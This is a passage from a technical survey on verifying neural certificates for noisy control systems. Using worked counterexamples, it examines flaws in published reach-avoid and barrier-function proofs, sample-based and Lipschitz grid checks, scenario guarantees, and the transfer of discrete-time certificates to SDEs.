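The proof goes wrong at the stopping time ψ, the first time that V leaves the interval from α_S up to β. V falls on average until ψ, so the process stopped at ψ is a supermartingale. But the claim about staying concerns what happens after ψ. A path that has succeeded so far has V = α_S at ψ, and if V(X) were still a supermartingale from then on, the maximal inequality would show that V climbs to β_S with probability at most α_S/β_S. The stopped process can't provide this bound because it is constant after ψ, and the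 process that continues enters states where V may rise on average.

When V is just above α_S, the probability that it reaches β_S before falling back to α_S is at most about α_S/β_S. This bound applies to a single climb. If the noise keeps pushing V back above α_S, V has infinitely many chances to reach β_S and eventually does.

The pendulum benchmark also violates the assumption about the equilibrium, because its noise is as strong in the upright position as anywhere else. The argument with (1 − p)ⁿ therefore applies, and the probability of remaining in the target forever is zero for any policy network and any certificate. Neustroev and colleagues nevertheless present the pendulum as certified to reach the target and remain there. In their other benchmark, geometric Brownian motion, the noise vanishes at zero and the system may well stay near zero with high probability, but the published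 conditions do not prove that it does.

The reach-avoid half of the theorem is unaffected, because its proof can stop when the path enters the target. Kong and colleagues adapt only that half and make no claim about staying in the target.

One repair is to require GV ≤ 0 at every state with V ≤ β_S, including states near the equilibrium. Then V(X), stopped when it reaches β_S, is a supermartingale from the time V reaches α_S, and the probability that V stays below β_S forever is at least 1 − α_S/β_S. If the noise in the small example were 0.5X instead of 0.5, GV would be −1.75x², the stronger condition would hold, and 0.4 would be a valid but conservative lower bound. The exact probability, starting from x² = 0.15, would be about 0.90.

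This repair fails if the noise persists where V has its minimum. At this minimum, the first derivatives of V are zero and the second derivatives cannot make the noise term negative, so GV is at least zero. No other choice of V avoids this problem, because a valid certificate would contradict the fact that the path leaves with probability one.

For noise that never dies down, a finite time limit gives a true statement. Suppose that GV ≤ k(β_S − V) wherever V < β_S. Then exp(kt)·(β_S − V) rises on average until V reaches β_S, where it equals zero. At time T it is at most exp(kT)·β_S on paths that have not yet reached that level, so

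P(V stays below β_S until time T) ≥ (1 − α_S/β_S)·exp(−kT).

In the small example, k = 1 is enough, since −2x² + 0.25 ≤ 0.25 − x². The claimed 0.4 becomes 0.4·exp(−T), which is about 0.15 after one unit of time and 0.003 after five. This exponential bound is better than the linear bound from Neustroev's talk, which falls to zero here after 0.4 units of time.

A bound on how often the system is outside the target may be more useful. In the small example GV = 0.25 − 2V, and GV averages zero in the long run because the mean of V settles down, so V averages 0.125. Since V is nonnegative and exceeds 0.25 whenever the state is outside the target, the state can be outside at most half the time. The true figure is 16%.

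### Safety forever with probability one

Work on control barrier functions has produced an even stronger claim, that a controller can keep a noisy system safe forever with probability one. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) describes the safe set by a function h that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. Without noise, it is enough that dh/dt ≥ −h, because h then shrinks no faster than exp(−t) and never reaches zero. Clark replaced dh/dt with Gh. The theorem stated that if every state with h > 0 has a control input that gives Gh ≥ −h, then a controller that always chooses such an input keeps the state in the safe set with probability one.

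The small example meets this condition. Let h = 4 − x², which is positive for |x| < 2. Then Gh = 2x² − 0.25, which is always greater than −h. According to the theorem, the state would never enter the region |x| > 2, but it eventually does, after about two million units of time on average. Ordinary simulations would almost never show such a failure, so Clark's numerical study of collision avoidance, in which the method kept the agents safe, is weak evidence that the method guarantees safety for all time.

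Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, refuted the theorem with an even simpler case. For Brownian motion and h(x) = x, the safe set is x ≥ 0 and Gh = 0, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which holds at every safe state. Yet about 32% of paths that start at x = 1 reach zero by time 1, and with probability one, a path eventually becomes negative. The condition controls the average of h, which stays at 1 here, and the average only weakly limits how low a single path can go.

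The error in the proof is in an induction over crossings. The proof picks a level θ, splits time into alternating intervals in which h is above or below θ, and proves a lower bound on h over one interval after another. This proves the bound for all time only if the intervals together cover all time. When a Brownian path first touches θ, it crosses that level infinitely often in an arbitrarily short time. As So and colleagues show, all the crossing times after the start coincide, so the induction never gets past the first touch. They list five later works that had used the almost-sure guarantee.

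Clark's paper also contains a version with a reciprocal barrier function B, which grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. In this version, the controller must keep GB below a limit that depends on h. The original proof used the same induction, and So and colleagues could neither confirm that proof nor find a counterexample. They instead proved the result using Tanaka's formula.

Their proof compares B with its starting value B₀. While B is above B₀, the condition limits its drift to a constant. The movements of B below B₀ can add at most half the local time of B at B₀. Local time is finite, so for any small δ we can choose a number M such that this contribution exceeds M with probability less than δ/2. The remaining process has constant drift, and a maximal inequality bounds the probability that it climbs very high before a given time. B therefore stays finite up to any time with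 probability one, and the state stays inside the safe set.

The choice B = 1/h turns this result into a corrected condition on h. Write μ for Gh and σ for the strength of the noise in h. The generator of 1/h is −μ/h² + σ²/h³, where the second term comes from the curvature of 1/h. Requiring this to be at most a(h), for a function a that increases from a(0) = 0, gives

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²·a(h).

The correction term σ²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the drift away from the boundary must too, unless the noise in h fades there. Brownian motion fails the new condition near zero, as it should. The system in the small example also fails it, since μ is about 7.6 and σ²/h is 39 at the state where h = 0.1.

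Unlimited control effort is not sufficient by itself. So and colleagues consider a drift for which μ/σ² = γ/hᵖ. If p is below 1 and σ does not fade near h = 0, h reaches zero with positive probability even though the drift becomes infinite there. For example, a drift of 1/√h is too weak when the noise is constant. If p is above 1, or p = 1 and γ ≥ ½, h never reaches zero. The corrected condition requires roughly γ = 1 at p = 1. This is the right rate of growth, but γ is twice as large as necessary.

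Real actuators have limits, and if the drift is bounded and noise of constant strength acts throughout a bounded safe set, the path leaves the set with probability one. Any certificate of permanent safety for such a system must therefore contain an error. Ordinary interval bounds on σ²/h are also infinite on any cell that touches the boundary, where h approaches zero, unless the noise fades fast enough there and the formula is simplified first. Because a neural network with continuous activations has bounded output on a bounded region, it cannot represent a reciprocal barrier function directly and has to represent h instead.

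The original condition still supports a bound over a finite time. If Gh ≥ −kh and h is at most c on the safe set, the argument with exp(kt) from the previous subsection gives

P(safe until time T) ≥ (h(x₀)/c)·exp(−kT).

For h = 4 − x² in the small example, c = 4 and k = 1/16 suffice, so a path that starts at 0.5 stays safe for five units of time with probability at least 0.69.

Zhang and colleagues base their guarantee on a bound of this type, but print the exponent as −cT instead of −kT. The printed version cannot be right, because multiplying h by a small constant shrinks c and so raises the bound, while the condition, the ratio h(x₀)/c and the true probability stay the same. For example, Brownian motion on the interval from −1 to 1 with h = 0.1·cos(πx/2) has k = π²/8 and c = 0.1. The printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.90 on the probability of staying inside from x = 0 until time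 1. The true probability is about 0.37, and the formula with k gives a valid bound of 0.29.

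## What a check at sampled states shows

Even if V is smooth and the analysis accounts for any path that leaves the verified region, we must still show that the inequalities hold at every state. The evidence that takes the least computation comes from evaluating them at finitely many states.

### Zero loss and the states in between

For sampled states x₁, …, x_N, the training loss described earlier is, apart from the term for the size of the weights,

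Σ max(V(xᵢ) − α, 0) + Σ max(β − V(xᵢ), 0) + Σ max(GV(xᵢ) + ε, 0),

where the first sum runs over the sampled start states, the second over the unsafe ones, and the third over those where the decrease condition applies. Only the sampled states appear in it, so V can violate the inequalities between them at zero loss.

In the small example, replace x² with

V(x) = x² + 0.0001·(1 + cos(200πx)).

This function differs from x² by at most 0.0002, but GV contains the second derivative of V, which even a ripple this small can change a lot. At the states 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on, the cosine is at its peak and curves downwards, which lowers GV by about 4.9. A check at these states therefore gives GV ≤ −5.2 every time. Halfway between them, the cosine curves upwards and raises GV by the same amount, so GV is positive at 0.505, 0.515 and every later midpoint up to about 1.6.

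Random samples would expose this ripple quickly because it covers most of the region, but they would have to be drawn after the last weight update to test the final network. Each training step draws new states but also changes the weights, so earlier batches tested earlier versions of V.

### Small regions and large risks

If an inequality fails on a share p of the domain, N independent uniform samples all miss the failing states with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about exp(−Np). If the failing states fill 1/100,000 of the domain, 100,000 samples all miss them about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in a billion takes about 2.1 million samples.

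Even a region this small can matter, because paths do not visit states uniformly. Suppose we multiply the noise in the small example by a factor c(x) and the drift by c(x)², where c equals 1 except in the two bands 0.5 < |x| < 0.50002 and falls linearly to zero in the middle of each. For V = x² this multiplies GV by c², so GV ≤ −0.25 still holds between the target and the unsafe set, except inside the bands. The bands fill 1 in 100,000 of the region |x| ≤ 2. A path from 0.55 has to cross one of them to reach the target, but it cannot, because the drift and the noise are both zero in the middle. The certificate gives a guaranteed probability of 91%, but the true probability from 0.55 is zero.

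Dynkin's formula shows which quantities matter instead of volume. Suppose that GV ≤ −ε outside a bad set B and GV ≤ M inside it, with M ≥ 0, and let T be the expected time that the path spends in B before it stops. If T is finite, the earlier proof still shows that the path stops with probability one, and it gives

P(V reaches β) ≤ (α + M·T)/β.

In the jammed system, M is zero, so the bound on reaching the unsafe set still holds, but T is infinite and the path never arrives. With the steep softplus certificate discussed earlier, T shrinks as the steepness grows, but M grows in proportion, so the guarantee stays false however thin the strip of violating states becomes.

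### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

Both the ripple and the jam rely on GV changing abruptly. A Lipschitz constant L for GV excludes such changes, because it guarantees that GV differs by at most L·|x − y| between any two states x and y. Suppose that every state where the decrease condition applies lies within a distance r of a checked state xᵢ. Then

GV(x) ≤ GV(xᵢ) + L·|x − xᵢ| ≤ GV(xᵢ) + L·r.

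Therefore, if GV ≤ −Lr at the checked states, GV is at most zero everywhere. The theorem needs a margin ε, which follows if GV ≤ −Lr − ε at those states. The same argument works for the conditions on V itself, with a Lipschitz constant for V. Each set needs its own covering, since the check tests V ≥ β only at states inside the unsafe set.

For V = x² in the small example, the slope of GV is −4x, so L = 8 between the target and the unsafe set. Eighteen evenly spaced states on each side are enough to prove the decrease condition. Fewer are needed if each checked state covers its own radius, −GV(xᵢ)/L, because GV is far below zero near the unsafe set and the radius there is large. The states 0.54, 0.655, 0.9 and 2 then cover one side. For the rippled certificate, L is about 3,100. With checks every 0.01, r is 0.005, so GV would have to be below −15.5 at every checked state. It is −5.2 at 0.50,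 so the test correctly rejects the certificate.

Before there were neural certificates for SDEs, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020) used the idea in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* for deterministic systems that combine continuous motion with jumps, such as a walking robot. They confined the claim to small balls around states recorded during safe runs, so they did not have to cover the whole region.

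The number of states needed to cover a whole region grows rapidly with the dimension. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the rule for a box in n dimensions: a grid with spacing 2r/√n puts every state within r of a grid point. With sides of length 4 and r = 0.04, the grid has 50 points in one dimension, about 5,000 in two, 18 billion in five and 10²² in ten. At a billion evaluations per second, checking the ten-dimensional grid would take about 300,000 years.

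Even in two dimensions, Mulagaleti and Del Prete needed between 2.1 and 2.8 million uniformly spaced states to check a learned barrier function for a deterministic, discrete-time system. They reduced this to between 110,000 and 270,000 by spacing the states more widely in the interior of the safe set, where the function can rise further before the system becomes unsafe. This is roughly a tenfold to twentyfold reduction, but the number of states still grows exponentially with dimension.

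The constant L is also harder to obtain for SDEs than for deterministic systems. In one dimension, the derivative of GV is

f′V′ + (f + g·g′)V″ + ½g²V‴.

A bound on L therefore requires bounds on the first three derivatives of V, and on the drift, the diffusion and their derivatives. If the controller is a neural network, f′ depends on the network's slope.

One shortcut is to estimate L as the largest slope between many pairs of sampled states. Mulagaleti and Del Prete do this for the closed-loop dynamics in their example, and they note that the result is a lower bound on the true constant. A proof needs an upper bound. For the rippled certificate, the slope of GV between any two multiples of 0.01 is at most 8. With L = 8 and r = 0.005, the test requires only GV ≤ −0.04 at the checked states and accepts the certificate. Random pairs would give a better estimate here, but they can miss a narrow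 steep region just as random states can.

### Limiting the slopes during training

*Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the Lipschitz constant part of the training. Tayal and colleagues learn a function h that is nonnegative on a given safe set, is negative on the unsafe set, and satisfies Gh ≥ −h everywhere. They rewrite each condition as a quantity that must not be positive, and ψ* is the bound on these quantities at the sampled states. The conditions then hold everywhere if L·r + ψ* ≤ 0.

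Before training, Tayal and colleagues set limits on the Lipschitz constants of the network, its Jacobian (the first derivatives), and the noise-weighted trace of its Hessian (the second derivatives). An existing test confirms such a limit for a network if a matrix built from the weights and the limit has no negative eigenvalues. They can extend the test to derivatives because the Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer is also a network with one hidden layer. Its activation is the derivative of the original activation, and its weights are products of the original weights. The same holds for the weighted trace, except that its activation is the second derivative of the original activation.

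The three matrix conditions enter the loss through −log det, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero from above. Tayal and colleagues treat a value of at most zero for this part of the loss as proof that the conditions hold, but this is not quite enough, because a matrix with two negative eigenvalues also has a positive determinant. The eigenvalues of the final matrices need a separate check, which takes little compute for their networks of 20 hidden neurons.

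| | Pendulum | Obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 2 | 3 |
| Limits for network, Jacobian, Hessian trace | 0.01, 0.4, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Resulting L | 2.4 | 4 |
| Distance r | 0.00016 | 0.01 |
| L·r | 0.00038 | 0.04 |
| ψ* | −0.00042 | −0.04002 |

A regular grid that meets these distances has about 48 million states for the pendulum and 42 million for the obstacle problem. Making L smaller does not by itself allow a coarser grid, because multiplying h by a constant changes L and the achievable margin in the same proportion and leaves the required distance unchanged.

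The paper's formula for L also omits a term. Gh contains the product of the gradient of h and the drift, so the product rule requires two terms: the gradient's Lipschitz constant times the largest drift, and the largest gradient times the drift's Lipschitz constant. The formula includes only the first. But it also includes the full noise term, although Gh contains only half of it. For the pendulum, this excess is larger than the missing term unless the controller is extremely steep.

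For the obstacle problem, in which a robot moves at speed 1, the surplus and the omission are both 1 and cancel if the robot never steers. The reported ψ* is small enough only for L up to 4.002, and the product-rule bound exceeds that if the steering rate is above about 0.06 anywhere in the region. The published numbers therefore do not complete the proof for this case, although a finer grid might.

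Tayal and colleagues conclude that the state never leaves the safe set. This does not follow even if the inequalities hold everywhere, because it relies on the kind of almost-sure theorem that So and colleagues had refuted. The inequalities support only a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time.

### The scenario guarantee

Kong and colleagues give up full coverage in order to reach higher dimensions. They first train V, and a policy if needed, by ordinary means. They then freeze everything except the last layer of V. If φⱼ(x) is the output of neuron j in the last hidden layer and θⱼ is its weight, then up to a constant

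V(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ φⱼ(x) and GV(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ Gφⱼ(x),

because the generator is linear. At a fixed state, the values φⱼ(x) and Gφⱼ(x) are just numbers, so every condition on V is a linear inequality in the weights θⱼ and the level β. Maximising β subject to these inequalities at N sampled states is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly even for a million states.

Their theorem concerns the solution of this program. Choose a share ε, a failure chance δ and any probability distribution over the region, and draw

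N ≥ 2·(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

independent states from it, where d is the number of weights in the last layer, including the constant. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the fitted certificate then violates the conditions on a set of probability at most ε under the sampling distribution. (In this theorem, ε is a share of states and not the margin in the decrease condition.)

The number d appears because the program fits the weights to the samples, so the samples are not an independent test. But the optimum of a linear program with d variables depends on at most d of its constraints, so the remaining samples, nearly all of them, act much like a fresh test. If the program also optimized the hidden layers or the policy, it would no longer be convex and the theorem would not apply.

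The confidence refers to the random draw of the samples. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) explains, for a related method, that if the procedure is repeated many times with new data, at most a fraction δ of the runs give a wrong answer. Kong and colleagues set δ = 10⁻⁹, so an unlucky draw is not a practical concern.

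They report the following results for a million samples. GBM stands for geometric Brownian motion, and the probability in the fourth column is 1 − 1/β.

| System | Neurons in last hidden layer | Violating share at most | Probability if no state violates | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2D | 16 | 0.0056% | 0.997 | 30 |
| GBM, 2D | 64 | 0.013% | 0.999991 | 92 |
| GBM, 3D | 64 | 0.013% | 0.99991 | 93 |
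| GBM, 4D | 16 | 0.0056% | 0.99991 | 31 |
| GBM, 5D | 16 | 0.0056% | 0.999 | 31 |
| GBM, 10D | 64 | 0.013% | 0.999994 | 94 |

With 100,000 samples the shares are ten times larger, up to 0.13%. The share and the runtime follow the width of the last hidden layer, and the dimension of the system has no visible effect on either. The five-dimensional system takes half a minute, whereas guaranteed bounds over cells took nearly 32 hours. (The formula above gives slightly larger shares, 0.0075% for 16 neurons. The reported figures agree with the exact binomial form of the same bound.)

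Refitting the last layer was necessary because each pre-trained network failed at some sampled state, whatever the value of β. Lowering β can always satisfy the condition on the unsafe set, so each of these networks must have violated nonnegativity, the limit on the start set or the decrease condition.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than one from cells. They argue that the violating set is very small, and that the bound 1 − 1/β applies if the constraints also hold there. They describe the method as a principled way to verify high-dimensional systems while "allowing a small chance of violation".

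The statement about the bound is true of any function that satisfies the inequalities everywhere, whether or not anyone has sampled it. The violating set is also unlikely to be empty, because the program raises β until sampled constraints block it, and states right next to those samples will often violate the same constraints slightly. On the start and unsafe sets, a slight violation only shifts the levels slightly. The phrase "small chance" is also misleading, because ε is a share of states under the sampling distribution, while the chance that the system fails depends on where its paths go.

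In the ten-dimensional benchmark, the region is the box from −100 to 100 in every coordinate and the target is the box from −25 to 25. The target fills (1/4)¹⁰ of the region, about one part in a million, far below the permitted violating share. Kong and colleagues draw 10% of their samples from each of the start, target and unsafe sets and the other 70% uniformly from the rest. This is a sensible choice for the levels because it limits violations to 0.13% of the start set and 0.13% of the unsafe set.

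It establishes much less about the decrease condition near the target. The states outside the target whose coordinates all lie between −42 and 42 have a total probability of about 0.012% under the sampling distribution, so the decrease condition could fail at every one of them without contradicting the guarantee. These states form a layer 17 units thick that every successful path must cross. The start states have coordinates of size 45 to 60, so most of the way to the target could lie in states where the certificate proves nothing. Checking the fitted certificate at another million states would help only a little. If none of them violated a condition, the share of states that could still violate one would fall to about 0.002%, which is still enough for a layer 10 units thick.

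There is no sign that the system itself behaves badly in this layer, and the benchmark has a certificate that one can verify by hand. For V = (x₁² + … + x₁₀²)²⁰, the coupling between coordinates cancels and GV is at most −28.8·V, which is negative at every state except the origin. The sum of squares is at most 30,825 on the start set and at least 57,600 in the corner that the benchmark marks as unsafe. The probability of reaching that corner before the target is therefore at most (30,825/57,600)²⁰, or about 4 in a million. This proof covers every state, provided that leaving the box elsewhere does not count as failure. The ten-dimensional result shows that the linear program scales, though on a system simple enough to certify by hand.

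If the conditions have a known Lipschitz constant L, a bound on the share of states that violate them can be used to show that they hold at every state. Mulagaleti and Del Prete observe that a set of small volume cannot contain a large ball, so every violating state is within a certain distance of a non-violating one. If the sampled conditions hold with a margin of L times that distance, no state violates the original conditions. For the pendulum of Kong and colleagues, the distance is about 0.1, so a moderate L would be enough. In the ten-dimensional benchmark, it is about 77, in a box that extends only 100 from its centre. The number of samples needed for a useful distance again grows exponentially with dimension. Salamati and colleagues also seek conditions that hold at every state with a stated confidence, for discrete-time systems with unknown dynamics. Kong and colleagues note that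 the number of samples this method needs also grows exponentially with dimension.

The samples could also come from a different distribution, since the theorem allows any. If states were sampled in proportion to the time paths spend in each region, ε would limit the expected share of time in the bad set. Multiplying this share by the mean duration of a path gives the time T in the bound (α + M·T)/β. This would still require an upper bound M on GV. The result would also hold only on average over the chosen starts, and the paths would have to come from a simulator, which has its own errors.

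Kong and colleagues cite work by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky on "almost Lyapunov functions" for deterministic systems whose velocity never vanishes. These functions decrease along paths except on a set of small volume. Because the velocity never vanishes, the state can't get stuck in that set. If the state moves at speed v or faster, it crosses a small ball of diameter D in about D/v, so V can rise by at most about M·D/v before falling again, where M is the maximum rate at which V rises. A long, thin bad region could follow a path for some distance, but states where V decreases lie close by on every side, so a limit on how fast V's rate of change varies keeps the rise small there too.

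Noise undermines this argument because the path no longer has a velocity that carries it through a region. It can turn back and enter the same region many times, and T has to include every visit. An equivalent result for SDEs would need a bound on T in terms of the size of the bad set and the strength of the noise. Kong and colleagues do not provide one, so their guarantee limits the share of violating states but gives no lower bound on the reach-avoid probability.

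## Certificates proved for a model that moves in time steps

The first neural certificates for noisy systems did not have to cover every moment of a path, because they assumed a system that moves in steps,

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), ω_k),

where ω_k is a random disturbance drawn afresh at each step. Such a certificate can be a complete proof about the stepped system. It says nothing yet about an SDE that the steps are meant to approximate.

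### The condition for a single step

In discrete time the decrease condition becomes

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where the average runs over the disturbance. It contains no derivatives, so V may have kinks, and ReLU networks are allowed.

The condition comes from computer science, where functions of this kind, called ranking supermartingales, prove that randomised programs, which run in discrete steps, terminate. In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues applied the idea to neural controllers in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*. They proved that a system reaches a target region with probability one and takes at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. They assumed that once the state enters the target, no disturbance can push it out. This assumption can hold in discrete time if disturbances are bounded, but constant noise in an SDE rules it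 out.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added the levels needed for safety. V must again be nonnegative, with levels 1 and β = 1/(1 − p) for a guaranteed probability p. The decrease condition applies outside the target wherever V is at most β. The proof follows V from step to step, replacing it by 0 once the state reaches the target and by β once V reaches that level. This process is a nonnegative supermartingale, so the maximal inequality applies as before. A single step may take the state deep into the unsafe set and skip the values of V in between, but the proof still counts this as a failure because V is high there.

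To get from finitely many states to all of them, Lechner and colleagues use a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At the grid points they require

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. If the state shifts by τ, the control input shifts by at most L_π·τ, so under the same disturbance the next state shifts by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. Multiplying this by L_V bounds the change in the left side. The final 1 in the formula covers the change in V(x).

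This check needs many more grid states when the steps approximate an SDE. Over a short step h, V falls by only about h times its rate of decrease, but K does not shrink with h, so the grid must be finer. In the small example with h = 0.01, x² falls by about 0.0025 per step at the edge of the target, and K is about 16 if we ignore steps that leave |x| ≤ 2. The grid then needs about 4,900 states on each side, whereas 18 were enough to check GV directly. Dividing h by ten multiplies the number of states by about ten, or by about 10ⁿ in n dimensions.

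### Bounding an average over the noise

Because the average of a neural network's output has no known general formula, Lechner and colleagues split the disturbances into cells, bound V(next state) from above on each cell by interval bound propagation, and add up the bounds with weights. Their printed formula weights each cell by volume, which equals its probability only after a change of variables that makes the disturbance uniform on a unit cube. A later version by Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, uses the probability of each cell directly:

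E[V(next state)] ≤ Σ P(cell)·(upper bound on V(next state) over the cell).

A simple example shows why the upper bounds matter. Suppose the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and V = x², so the true average of V is 1/3. With four equal cells, the largest values of V in each cell are 1/16, 1/4, 9/16 and 1, and their average gives an upper bound of 0.469. With 100 equal cells, the bound is 0.338. As the number of cells grows, the bound approaches 1/3 but never falls below it.

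The midpoint rule, a quadrature formula, evaluates V at the centre of each cell instead. With four cells it gives 0.328, which is much closer than 0.469 to the true average of 1/3 but is too low. If the proof requires an average of at most 0.33, a check that uses the midpoint rule would pass a certificate that violates the condition. Quadrature is sound only with a proven bound on its error, and for a neural network that bound requires limits on the network's derivatives.

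A sample average also easily misses rare disturbances with large effects, which a safety certificate has to account for. In the small example with steps of h = 0.1, the next state is 0.9x + 0.158Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. From x = 1.68, it lands at 2 or beyond about once in 1,000 steps. A certificate for 99.9% must be at least 1,000 on the unsafe set, so these rare landings add at least 1 to the expected next value of V. But 100 sampled disturbances include no such landing about 90% of the time. If V falls by 0.5 on average over such a sample, its expected value rises by about 0.5 or more.

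Lechner and colleagues rule out sampling in the verifier because it gives only statistical bounds. They do sample next states during training, where errors cannot invalidate the proof. Statistical bounds would also need many samples. For values between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about a billion samples at a single state to estimate the average to within 0.1 with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

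Cells are simplest to use when the disturbance is bounded, as Badings and colleagues assume. A normally distributed disturbance has no largest value, so the outermost cell extends to infinity, and the bound on V over that cell may be infinite too. All three papers also assume that the state space is bounded and that the dynamics map it into itself. A time-stepped model of an SDE with constant noise violates this assumption, because a normally distributed disturbance can carry the state out of any bounded region in one step. Truncating the disturbance restores the assumption but changes the model again, and the proof must then account for the discarded probability.

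### Certificates for very high probabilities

Badings and colleagues address a different difficulty. Since V must rise from at most 1 on the start set to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set, its Lipschitz constant is at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1)/(distance between the two sets).

In the small example this distance is 1.4, so a 99.9999% guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 714,000 and a correspondingly fine grid.

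Their remedy is to let the network represent the logarithm of the certificate. If U = ln V, then U has to rise only from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)), which is 13.8 for 99.9999%, and the smallest possible Lipschitz constant drops to about 10. The decrease condition becomes

ln E[exp(U(next state))] ≤ U(x) − ε.

For a given function U, this is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the average of U, because the exponential gives more weight to upward jumps. Badings and colleagues report that the benefit of the smaller range outweighs this difficulty. In the small example, the certificate exp(1.9x²) rises from 1.98 on the start set to 1,998 on the unsafe set, but a network would only have to learn 1.9x², which rises from 0.68 to 7.6.

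They also used weighted norms to compute tighter Lipschitz constants, and refined the grid only where a finer one could remove a violation. With these changes, they verified discrete-time guarantees as high as 99.9999%.

More recent work has partly moved away from neural networks. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) argue in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* that a time-invariant certificate needs a large network, while verifiers handle only simple architectures. They use polynomials R(x, i), where x is the state and i is the number of steps remaining. The exact probability of success with i steps remaining equals the average, over the disturbance, of the probability at the next state with i − 1 steps remaining. R needs to satisfy this relation only approximately, and the final bound subtracts the accumulated slack.

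Polynomials also allow the average over the noise to be computed exactly. For the stepped example with h = 0.1, the average of (0.9x + 0.158Z)² is exactly 0.81x² + 0.025, because only the mean and variance of Z enter. However, the dynamics must be polynomial or have suitable relaxations, which makes the method awkward for most neural policies. The result also still applies only to the stepped model, which has no states between steps.

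### Jumping over an unsafe strip

The usual time-stepped model of an SDE comes from the Euler–Maruyama scheme, which holds the drift and the diffusion fixed during each step:

x_{k+1} = x_k + h·f(x_k) + √h·g(x_k)·Z_k.

In the small example this is x_{k+1} = (1 − h)x_k + 0.5√h·Z_k. The mean of x² after one step is (1 − h)²x² + 0.25h, so V = x² changes on average by

h·GV + h²x².

The second term is never negative, so if x² decreases on average in the stepped model, GV is negative too, and in this example the decrease condition carries over to the SDE. This depends on the choice of x² and does not hold for stepped models in general.

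Suppose instead that the path starts at x = 3 and the unsafe set is the strip from 1 to 1.2, while the target is still |x| ≤ 0.5. With h = 1, the factor 1 − h is zero, so the next state is 0.5Z wherever the current state is. It lies in the target with probability 68.3% and in the strip with probability 1.45%. If it lies in neither, the model draws again. The probability of landing in the strip before the target is therefore 1.45/(1.45 + 68.3), or about 2%.

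The continuous path starts above the strip and reaches the target with probability one. Since it cannot jump, it must pass through every state between 3 and 0.5, including the strip, so its reach-avoid probability is zero.

The stepped model also has a valid certificate. Let V be 40 on the strip, 0 in the target and 1 elsewhere. From every state, the average next value is 40 × 0.0145 + 0.303, or about 0.885, so V falls by at least 0.115 on average from any state outside the target. Narrow ramps inside the target and beside the strip make V continuous and raise the average to about 0.92, so V still falls by 0.08. The guaranteed probability is 1 − 1/40 = 97.5%. Every inequality is true, so a finer grid or a tighter bound on the noise would not reveal an error.

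With shorter steps, the model rarely jumps over this strip. For h = 0.01, a step from the upper edge at 1.2 has mean 1.188 and standard deviation 0.05, so its chance of landing below 1 is less than 1 in 10,000. The model could still jump over a much narrower strip at this step size. Even when the unsafe set is large, a continuous path can cross its edge and return between two steps, which is also why simulations undercount crossings.

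Time steps also change how quickly the system settles. Neustroev and colleagues compare dX = −½X dt + dW with the stepped model x_{t+1} = ½x_t + η_t, where η_t is standard normal. The stepped model's mean halves at each step, so it decays at rate ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the SDE's mean decays at rate 0.5. After ten units of time, the SDE retains about seven times as much of its initial mean as the stepped model does. An upper bound on the time to reach a target could therefore hold for the stepped model but be too short for the SDE. Neustroev and colleagues conclude that discrete-time certificates offer no formal guarantee in continuous time. This is true of a certificate on its own, but an additional proof can sometimes provide one.

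### What a transfer proof needs

One way to close it is to recover the inequality for GV from the inequality for a step. A Taylor expansion of V around x shows that the average change over an Euler–Maruyama step differs from h·GV(x) by at most C·h², where C depends on the drift, the diffusion and the derivatives of V up to the fourth. If V falls by at least ε on average in the stepped model, then

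GV(x) ≤ −ε/h + C·h.

If the right side is negative at every state where the theorem needs a decrease, the continuous-time theorem applies. It covers every moment of the path, so we need no separate argument for the time between steps. The strip certificate fails this test because, apart from the ramp, V is constant between the strip and the starting state, so GV is zero there. A ReLU certificate also fails, because its second derivatives do not exist at the kinks.

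For systems without noise, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, work out such a margin explicitly. They certify controllers for groups of robots and vehicles, and use Euler steps of length T because neural network verifiers expect discrete-time models. Suppose that the state moves at speed M or less and that its velocity has Lipschitz constant L_x. After a time s within the step, the velocity has changed by at most L_x·M·s, so the Euler step misses the true end state by at most ½L_x·M·T². The resulting error in V is at most L_V times as large. The rate of change of V also varies during the step, and its average differs from its initial value by at most ½L_V̇·M·T, where L_V̇ is the Lipschitz constant of that rate. Dividing the first error by T and adding the second gives

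½T·(L_V·L_x + L_V̇)·M.

Zhou and colleagues add L_V·ε̂ because they also replace the dynamics with a trained network, whose error they take to be ε̂. If the stepped inequality holds with this total margin at every state, the continuous one should follow. But their theorem uses the speed of a single robot, whereas the proof needs the larger combined speed of the robot and its neighbours. Also, ε̂ is the largest error found on a grid, and the error between grid points could be larger.

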